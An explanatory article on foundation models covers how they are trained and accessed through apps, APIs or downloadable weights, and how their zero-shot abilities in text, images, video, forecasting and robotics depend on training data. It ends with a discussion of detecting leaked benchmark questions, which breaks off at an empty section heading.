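# Foundation models: zero-shot ability, ethical risks, and access through APIs or released weights

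## What a foundation model is and how people get access to one

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then use for many different tasks. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on foundation models, as do image generators and coding assistants. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which is why a great many people and firms build on models made by a few companies. Developers offer access through an app, through a programming interface, or as a file to download, and the type of access affects what people can do with a model and how much they can find out about it.

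### One model, three jobs

A publisher might use a language model to translate, an employer might use the same model to screen job applications, and a software firm might use it to write code. The developer did not prepare the model specifically for any of these jobs.

A foundation model's training begins with pretraining, a general stage in which the developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the text is "the French word for bread is" and the next token is "pain", the penalty is about 4.6 if the model gave "pain" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if it gave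 0.5. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process for the rest of the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. They hold what the model has learned from its data, and there is no separate list of rules or facts that someone could read. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it.

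The publisher needs only a prompt with an instruction to translate, followed by the text. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The use is zero-shot if the prompt contains no worked examples and nobody trained the model specifically for the task, and few-shot if the prompt contains a handful of examples. If the employer wants a model closer to its own habits, it can continue training the model on a few thousand old applications and its recruiters' decisions. This is called fine-tuning. It changes the weights and produces a second model that imitates the recruiters, including their bad habits. The software firm might leave the weights alone and write a program around the model that shows it the relevant files, runs the code it produces and feeds back the error messages.

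Developers also fine-tune a model before customers get access to it. After pretraining alone, a model only continues the text it is given. To turn it into an assistant, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, then rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the answer to a sum. At this stage, developers also train most models to refuse certain requests.

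A finished product usually contains more than the model. Bengio and colleagues use "model" for the trained network and "system" for the network plus its chat window, web access, filters and other parts. This difference matters for much of what later sections say about safeguards (measures against harmful use), because a filter that runs on the provider's computers is not part of the weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research have to apply.

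### Where the term comes from

The term "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They defined a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. Their examples were BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in missing words; GPT-3, from OpenAI; and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and text together. The definition covers more than language, and researchers have since built foundation models for proteins and robot control. Bengio and colleagues mostly use "general-purpose AI" to mean much the same thing.

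Bommasani and colleagues organised their account around emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a behaviour arises from training without anyone designing it. Their standard example is GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. The larger model could take on a new task from a description in the prompt, which its makers had neither specifically trained it to do nor expected. (The next section explains how training on next-token prediction can produce this ability.) Homogenisation means that many applications are built on the same model. By 2021, nearly all of the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT and T5.

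They saw both as long trends. In older machine learning, a program learned from examples how to do a task, and one algorithm served many tasks, but experts still had to choose which features of the data it should look at. From about 2010, deep learning networks learned the features themselves, and one network design served many tasks. With foundation models, developers reuse the trained network itself. Fixing the base model can therefore improve every system built on it, but a flaw can also spread to all of them. If the model in the example learned during pretraining to associate some names with menial work, the employer's screening tool may inherit that association, as may any other employer's tool built from the same weights.

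Bommasani and colleagues worried more about the combination of these trends than about either one alone. Nobody can list in advance what a model with emergent abilities will do well or badly, yet thousands of products may already depend on it. Models therefore have to be tested after training, by someone with enough access to do it, and most questions about testing in this field start from these two requirements.

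Some researchers objected that the name "foundation model" presents these models as the foundation of AI itself, even though a system trained only on text has no grounding in perception and action. Another worry was that a new label would obscure existing criticism of large language models. Bommasani and Liang replied in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that the word describes the model's role in supporting what people build on it, and that a foundation can be shaky.

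### Levels of access

A developer can share a trained model in several ways. Bengio and colleagues arrange these on a scale, and the table below follows its main steps. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers.

| Level of access | What a user can do | What remains out of reach | Example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
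| Hosted app | Type requests into one particular app or website | Building the model into other software | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
| API | Send requests from any program, usually at a price per token | Seeing or changing the weights | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Upload training examples and use the customised model | Downloading the customised model | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for existing customers only |
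| Downloadable weights | Run, study and alter the model on one's own machines | Checking the training data or repeating the training | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), Ergo (Amazon) |
| Fully open | Inspect the data and code as well, and retrain from scratch | Nothing, given the hardware | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, released November 2025) |

The full scale has two more steps. The lowest is for models that a developer keeps entirely to itself. The other, just below fully open models, is for models released with weights, data and code under a licence that restricts their use, such as BLOOM from the BigScience project. The first three rows of the table list closed models, and the last two list open-weight models.

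With a hosted app, the employer in the example needs someone to paste in applications one at a time. An API lets the employer's own software process thousands overnight, though every application passes through the provider's computers. With downloaded weights, the employer can keep the applications in the building and invite a researcher to examine the network directly. The researcher could also search the training data for the source of a bias, but only if the model is fully open.

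Fine-tuning through an API is becoming harder to find. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was changing the availability of its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to a notice that a customer posted in the developer forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, the company is winding down the service, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Customers who want to keep fine-tuning language models may soon have to download a model to do so.

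Customers of a closed model also know little about what they are buying. When Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the news article *Behold Mythos!* listed the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. Customers can also lose access, as everyone did in 2026 when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline under an export-control order. Nobody can withdraw released weights in this way once people have copied them.

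Not everyone who can download a model can use it, however. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, meaning whether a component is available at all, from access, meaning whether a given person has the money, hardware and skill to use it. They calculated what it took to run Llama 3.1 405B in early 2025. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total. Fine-tuning all of its weights takes 3.25 terabytes, about eight times as much memory. Models have grown since then. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and at the same precision the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes.

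Most people therefore use large open-weight models indirectly. They can rent the hardware, or pay a hosting company that runs the weights and sells access through its own API, which is much like using a closed model. They can also use a smaller model instead. Developers often make these by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Solaiman and colleagues noted that small distilled versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer.

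### Why "open-weight" does not mean "open source"

Newspapers and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), said that in AI the phrase mainly refers to open weights. For ordinary software, the phrase means that a program comes with its source code, the human-readable text from which programmers build it, and with a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on for any purpose. Weights are more like the finished program than the source code. People can run and even modify them, but developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data and training code private.

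In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition of open source maintained by the Open Source Initiative, which has defined the term for software since 1998. None of the sixteen supplied the account of training data that the definition requires. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that a model people can download without seeing how its makers built it is only "open distribution". He says that without the training data, outsiders cannot study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or properly audit how fairly the model represents different groups.

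The models also differ in their licences. Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully open OLMo models, sorted the current terms in the lecture *Open Language Models*. DeepSeek's models use the MIT licence and OpenAI's gpt-oss uses Apache 2.0, both standard software licences that allow nearly any use. Other licences set conditions. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million, and Meta's Llama licence prohibits certain uses. Courts have tested few of these terms, so it is unclear how binding they are.

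Some models are fully open. Lambert lists examples from BLOOM in 2022 to Olmo 3, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code.

### A short history of release

Researchers used to publish their models routinely. OpenAI departed from this practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. In 2020, it sold access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the weights, which let it monitor how customers used the model and cut some of them off. API access became the usual arrangement for the strongest models. In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them.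 About a week later, someone posted the files online, and Meta could not get them back. In July, it released the successor, Llama 2, for general download.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on several tests. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Chinese developers still kept the lead in open weights, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

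At the start of December 2026, the strongest model on public sale was closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index on 3 December, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model was Ergo, with 323, which Amazon (2026) had released two days before the comparison. Amazon said that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. Raschka added that companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they keep private.

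Chinese open-weight models are also widely used. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cited figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the previous year. Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in the story, but Mozilla's figures also show wide use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

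## How a model does a task it was never trained on

Language models are pretrained only to predict the next token, but those that are large enough and trained on varied enough text can also translate, summarise and answer questions. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers found ways to make this ability more reliable. Others built models for images, video, forecasting and robots in a similar way, although the meaning of "zero-shot" varies by field.

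### Why predicting text teaches tasks

Write a text as a sequence of tokens *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ. A language model gives the whole text a probability by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

*p*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = *p*(*s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

The penalty for one token is −log *p*, so the penalty for the text is the sum

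*L* = −Σᵢ log *p*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the weights to make *L* as small as possible over the whole dataset.

Some tokens are easy to predict from grammar or common phrases, but others are hard. Suppose a web page contains an English sentence, then the words "which in French is", then the French sentence. A model can't give the right French words a high probability unless its weights encode something about how to translate. In the same way, training penalises a model that can't answer the questions on a quiz page, or can't summarise a long forum post that ends with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a one-line summary. The model can learn from these passages without anyone labelling them as examples of a task.

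Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) made this argument more precisely in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2. A system for one task estimates *p*(output | input). A system for many tasks must estimate *p*(output | input, task), because the same English paragraph needs a different output for translation than for summary. Engineers had often handled this by building a separate component for each task. But words can also state the task, so one sequence can contain the instruction, the input and the output, such as "translate to french", then the English text, then the French text. The sum *L* for that sequence already includes the penalty on the French text, which is the only penalty a purpose-built translation system would be trained to reduce. A model that predicted every such sequence as well as possible would therefore translate as well as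 possible. Real training stops far short of that point, and in the team's early experiments models learned tasks this way much more slowly than from labelled examples.

The argument also depends on ordinary text containing enough tasks. For GPT-2, the team gathered about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. They filtered out non-English pages, but some English pages still contained bits of French, including a remark that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". OpenAI's public announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described the data as containing "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks".

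Some of these demonstrations are obvious. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that many websites are lists of trivia questions with answers, which is what a developer would collect to train a question-answering system. They suspected that material like this explains much of the zero-shot ability of language models. If so, a task the model was "never trained on" was often in its training data, though nobody chose to put it there. The next section looks at how often test tasks were really new.

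### How a prompt selects a task

A prompt works by making the desired output the most likely continuation. When the publisher from the earlier example sends "Translate into French:" and a paragraph, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and a program picks a token and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often compare the probabilities the model gives each listed answer instead of having it write one.

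Adding a few characters to a prompt can make a large difference to a model's output. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 news articles followed by "TL;DR:" and kept the first three sentences it wrote. These scored 21.4 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, compared with 15.0 without the hint. The hint clearly triggered something like summarising, but the summaries were poor, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

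GPT-2 did better at answering questions about a passage, scoring 55 out of 100 on a test called CoQA, against about 89 for people. That score matched or beat three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 of the test's questions and answers. Radford and colleagues found that the model often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. They concluded that its zero-shot performance was still far from usable in practice. Their tests of translation and factual questions also put worked examples in the prompt, which people would now call few-shot.

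In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared prompts systematically. They trained eight models with the same objective, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and tested each with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and as many as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). The table gives some results for the largest model. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

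| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions, % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions: detailed factual questions, % correct | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| French to English translation, BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage, % correct | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 with no examples scored higher than the 50.1% achieved by a model that Google had fine-tuned for such questions. But it did much worse than fine-tuned models on Natural Questions.

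The translation example probably made the request clearer, since one translated sentence can't teach anyone French, yet it raised the score by 12.5 points. The task is also unclear in LAMBADA. A plain passage doesn't show that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, and many longer continuations make sense. Several fill-in-the-blank examples fix this, but one is not enough. A low zero-shot score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt didn't elicit it.

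Examples didn't always help. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, even with 32 examples and several phrasings of the task. Brown and colleagues did not determine whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training.

### Training models to follow instructions

Web pages rarely consist of an instruction followed by a helpful response, so instructions are unusual text for a pretrained model to continue. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, thought this mismatch might explain GPT-3's weaker zero-shot results. Their remedy was instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets and used them to fine-tune a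 model with 137 billion weights. They called the result FLAN.

To test FLAN on new tasks, its developers sorted the datasets into twelve groups by task type and left one whole group out of fine-tuning at a time. For example, the version tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was fine-tuned on no inference datasets, and on no paraphrasing datasets either, because the two tasks are similar. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was larger.

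The instructions themselves contributed to the gain. When the team fine-tuned the model on the same datasets without them, it did much worse on new tasks. Training on more groups of tasks also generally helped. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. It also did little for tasks that already amounted to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds almost nothing.

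Webson and colleagues ran a similar experiment at the same time with a smaller model, T0, which has 11 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on prompts that 36 volunteers had written in varied styles, and left out four types of task, including inference and working out whom a pronoun refers to. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although it is about a sixteenth of the size.

The two teams scored their models differently. For the 20-of-25 result, Wei and colleagues used whichever instruction worked best on a separate set of labelled examples. Webson and colleagues argued that this leaks information, since someone with a truly new task has no labelled examples to choose with. They reported the median over all their wordings, which is a better guide to what an ordinary user would get. In both experiments, "unseen" means that the fine-tuning data contained no datasets of that type, though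 the pretraining text could still have contained the task in some form.

### Working through a problem before answering

Models of this period were still bad at problems that take several steps. Other researchers had shown that including worked solutions in the prompt helped. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that one sentence could give much of the same improvement. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model write out its reasoning. Then they sent the question and the reasoning back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer from the text it wrote next.

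This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school problems. It may help because, in next-token prediction, each token depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model has just written. If the model writes "3 boxes of 12 make 36", it can use the 36 in the next step, whereas a model that must answer at once has no written intermediate results to use.

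The sentence brought no gain on two tests of common sense. Prompts with eight worked solutions still did better on arithmetic, at 93.0% on MultiArith. Some of the improvement came from the form of the answers. In one test, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%, but changing only the phrase that asked for the answer raised it to 53.8%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a score of 12.8% probably means that many replies were not in a form the scoring program could use.

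These results are dated, and the leading models now solve problems like those in GSM8K with little difficulty. Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning by default, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and so makes the reasoning that led to them more likely. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 therefore reason at length without a special prompt. Agents extend this process. The software firm's assistant, which receives the results of the code it writes, can work through dozens of steps on a project that began after the developer trained the model.

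This kind of training makes the term "zero-shot" harder to apply. A model that has practised on many maths problems isn't doing a new type of task when it solves another one, even if that problem is new.

### Matching images with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, gets its zero-shot ability by matching images with text. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They trained two neural networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP compares the two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

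During training, CLIP handles 32,768 image–caption pairs at a time. It computes the similarity of every image to every caption, more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are correct. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of image *i* to caption *j*. The penalty for image *i* is

−log [ exp(*t* × *s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t* × *s*ᵢⱼ) ]

The fraction in brackets is a softmax, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The penalty is again −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption. CLIP also computes the penalty in the other direction, using the probability it gives to the right image for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two. This is called a contrastive loss, because it raises the scores of true pairs and lowers those of false pairs. CLIP learns the multiplier *t* along with its weights. The team capped *t* at 100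 because training became unstable above that.

The CLIP team first tried to train a model to write each caption word by word. The model learned slowly because people describe the same picture in so many ways. Picking the right caption from a list is easier, and CLIP learned to recognise objects much faster that way.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes each class name as a caption, such as "A photo of a dog," and CLIP measures how similar each caption is to the image. It multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, *t*, to get a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it takes the exponential of each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials. If the similarities for three captions are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.21, and *t* is 100, the scores are 28, 26 and 21, and the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.1%. Subtracting the highest score from all three before taking the exponential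 keeps the numbers small without changing the probabilities.

| Caption | Similarity | Times 100 | exp(score − 28) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.28 | 28 | 1 | 88% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.26 | 26 | 0.135 | 12% |
| A photo of a horse. | 0.21 | 21 | 0.0009 | 0.1% |

The last column is each exponential divided by the sum of all three, 1.136. Without the multiplier, the three probabilities would be about 34%, 34% and 32%, so most of CLIP's apparent confidence comes from multiplying small differences by 100. The probabilities also depend on which captions are in the list. Given a photo of a bus, CLIP would still divide 100% among the dog, cat and horse captions.

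The captions work better than bare class names because a name alone can be ambiguous ("crane" can be a bird or a machine) and because most text in the training data was in full sentences. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, adding the phrase "A photo of a" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 phrasings raised it by another 3.5.

CLIP's best zero-shot score on ImageNet was 76.2%, up from 11.5% for the previous zero-shot attempt. It matched ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. CLIP had used none of those labels, but it had seen many of the same kinds of object. Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" to refer to new datasets, whereas in computer vision it had previously referred to new categories of object. To collect CLIP's training data, they searched for text containing any of a list of terms that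 included every entry in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its categories.

CLIP was weak at tasks for which web captions are little help, such as counting objects, reading German traffic signs, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in tissue. On most datasets it scored 10 to 25 points lower than a simple classifier that Radford and colleagues trained on CLIP's image features with labelled examples. A later section covers the social biases CLIP learned from web captions.

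### Video, forecasts and robots

A video generator learns to produce footage that fits a text description or continues an image. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this training let Google's generator Veo 3 do other visual tasks. They gave it an image as the first frame and an instruction, then judged the video it produced. For a maze, they told it to slide a red circle along the path to a green one. On mazes of five by five squares, Veo 3 succeeded at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier.

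Nobody had trained or adapted Veo 3 for mazes, or for nearly all of the other tasks in the study, though its training data may still have included clips of people solving mazes. Veo 3 was better at separating objects from their background when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are common in the videos it was trained on. It was less accurate than specialist programs at tracing the edges of objects, and it did worse than chance on visual puzzles that involved rotation or reflection. A language model also rewrites users' prompts before Veo receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues thought that the language model had probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They confirmed that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the image.

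Forecasting models work with time series, which are measurements in order of time, such as a shop's daily sales. Developers pretrain a model on a large collection of series. A user then supplies the history of another series as the prompt, and the model continues it. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) points out that only the series is new in this case. The task is still forecasting, whereas a language model can take on a different type of task.

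*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) tested a forecasting model with a standard design on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 test cases from 55 datasets. The zero-shot version ranked among the best forecasting models. A version with more training data made the most accurate forecasts, but its data overlapped with 23 of the test cases, so the researchers did not count its score as zero-shot. The older approach of fitting a separate formula to each series remains competitive. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) compared a new method of this kind with five pretrained models on 25 datasets. The new method had the lowest error on one measure, but all five pretrained models beat it on the other.

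Training data for robots is hard to collect because recording demonstrations on real machines is slow and expensive. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RDT2*, used no robots in training. They gave people about 100 handheld grippers with cameras and recorded more than 10,000 hours of household tasks in over 100 homes. They then converted the recorded hand movements into tokens and trained an open-weight image-and-text model to predict them. The model takes a camera image and an instruction in everyday language as its prompt and generates the movement as the continuation.

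Liu and colleagues then ran the model on robot arms it had no data from, in three rooms that were not in the recordings, with newly bought objects and instructions that were not in the training set. The arms had the same models of camera and gripper as the handheld devices, though. The tasks were simple, such as picking up a named object, wiping a table or pressing a button, so the novelty was mainly in the combination of arm, room, object and wording. They reported that the model could do these tasks but that its success rate was "not high". For harder tasks they fine-tuned it first, and it then folded clothes successfully in 77% of trials.

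## How far zero-shot ability extends beyond the training data

A request can be new to a foundation model in several ways. It may be a new example of a familiar task, as when the publisher from the earlier example sends in a new paragraph. Models handle these well. It may be a new combination, such as a rental contract written as a sonnet, since the training data contains many contracts and many sonnets but perhaps no contract in sonnet form. Models do some of these well and others badly. Or it may be a new kind of task, which nothing in the training data resembles. Such tasks are hard to identify, because nobody can be sure what is missing from trillions of words of text.

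One way to test whether a model can go beyond its training data is to leave something out of that data on purpose. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained models on number problems that never included zero, and the models did poorly when zero appeared in the test. Accuracy rose quickly once the training data included a few examples with zero, and a model first trained on ordinary language needed fewer of them.

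### Common and rare concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how much the zero-shot ability of image models depends on their training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurred in five collections of captioned images used for pretraining. They counted an image only if its caption contained the word for the concept and an image-tagging program detected the concept in the image. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

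Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For a classifier, if *n* is the number of training examples of a concept,

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *n*

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. Multiplying *n* by 10 always adds *b* points. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples therefore adds 2*b* points, and so does going from 10,000 to 1,000,000, but the same gain costs 9,900 extra examples in one case and 990,000 in the other.

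Models might also do well on common concepts because the training data contains images that closely resemble the test images. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. A model trained on the rest was much less accurate, but the straight line remained.

Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training collections. The team built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. On this test, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The gap seemed to be narrowing among larger models, for which each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

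The study compares concepts within existing datasets, so it doesn't prove that developers must collect exponentially more data to improve. They can also train differently on the data they have. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that shows the model rare concepts more often. A model trained this way scored about 6 points higher on "Let It Wag!" than two comparable models and about the same on ImageNet, with about half as many training samples.

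Language models show a similar dependence on their data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four text collections and compared each collection's word frequencies with those of ten benchmarks. Their measure was

−Σ *q*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

where *q*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the benchmark and *p*(*w*) is its share in the training text. This is the average penalty for predicting the benchmark's words from training frequencies alone. Collections with a lower penalty produced more accurate models on all ten benchmarks.

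The team then selected training documents whose words matched seven of the tests, keeping the total amount of training text fixed. In one collection, accuracy on those seven tests rose as the selection became stricter, but accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. A developer could therefore raise some zero-shot scores without improving the model in general or using any test questions.

Word counts are much less useful for predicting whether an individual answer is right. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often phrases from general-knowledge questions appeared in a model's 1.3-trillion-token training text. The counts separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probabilities the model gave to its own answers were better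 predictors.

### New combinations of familiar things

If models could freely combine what they know, they would not need training examples of each rare combination. Two 2025 studies of CLIP reached different conclusions about whether it can do this.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on photos of objects that had never appeared together in its training data. CLIP matched captions to these photos about as well as it did for combinations it had seen in training. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies, which for two objects is the square root of their product. If one object occurs a million times and the other 100 times, the mean is 10,000, so the rarer object limits the result.

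Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that unusual pairings did hurt. They measured how strongly two words go together in captions by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) ]

This measure is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps rare words from distorting the result. Qu and Xie generated images of 200,000 pairs and asked CLIP to name one of the objects. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the least usual pairs than for the 5% with the most usual. Pasting a small picture of an unrelated object into a real photo lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. The largest model they tried did only slightly better than the smallest. LLaVA,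 a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, had the same weakness.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. For their main results, Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right photo was among the top ten. A photo with both objects stands out even if CLIP processes each one separately. Qu and Xie's task required CLIP to name one object while another competed for the label.

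### Detecting leaked test questions

Much of the evidence that models can do new things comes from benchmarks. This evidence is weaker when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data, a problem called contamination. Researchers check for it in several ways.

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the questions | The training data | Misses reworded questions |
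| Check whether the model finds the questions unusually easy to predict | The model's output probabilities | Some text is predictable anyway |
| Prompt the model to reproduce the questions or answers | Ordinary use of the model | Failure doesn't prove that the data is clean |
| Change the questions and compare scores | Ordinary use, and new versions of the test | The new version may be easier or harder |

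*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search program that cuts each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and calculates what share of them occur in the training text. A question counts as clean if the share is below 20% and "dirty" if it is 80% or above. However, developers rarely publish their training data, and *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that reworded questions can escape such searches and still inflate scores.

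*No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes a probability method that takes the 20% of a question's tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability and averages their log-probabilities. A question from the training data should contain few tokens with very low probability. Results with such methods are mixed. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), three methods that look for traces of memorised questions could not reliably tell contaminated image-and-text models from clean ones. Changing the questions worked better, because only the contaminated models then did clearly worse.

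Direct prompting can be a very effective way to reveal that a model has memorized parts of a test. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about a popular test in which models fix bugs in real software. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to draw out details. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

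### How much leaked questions raise scores

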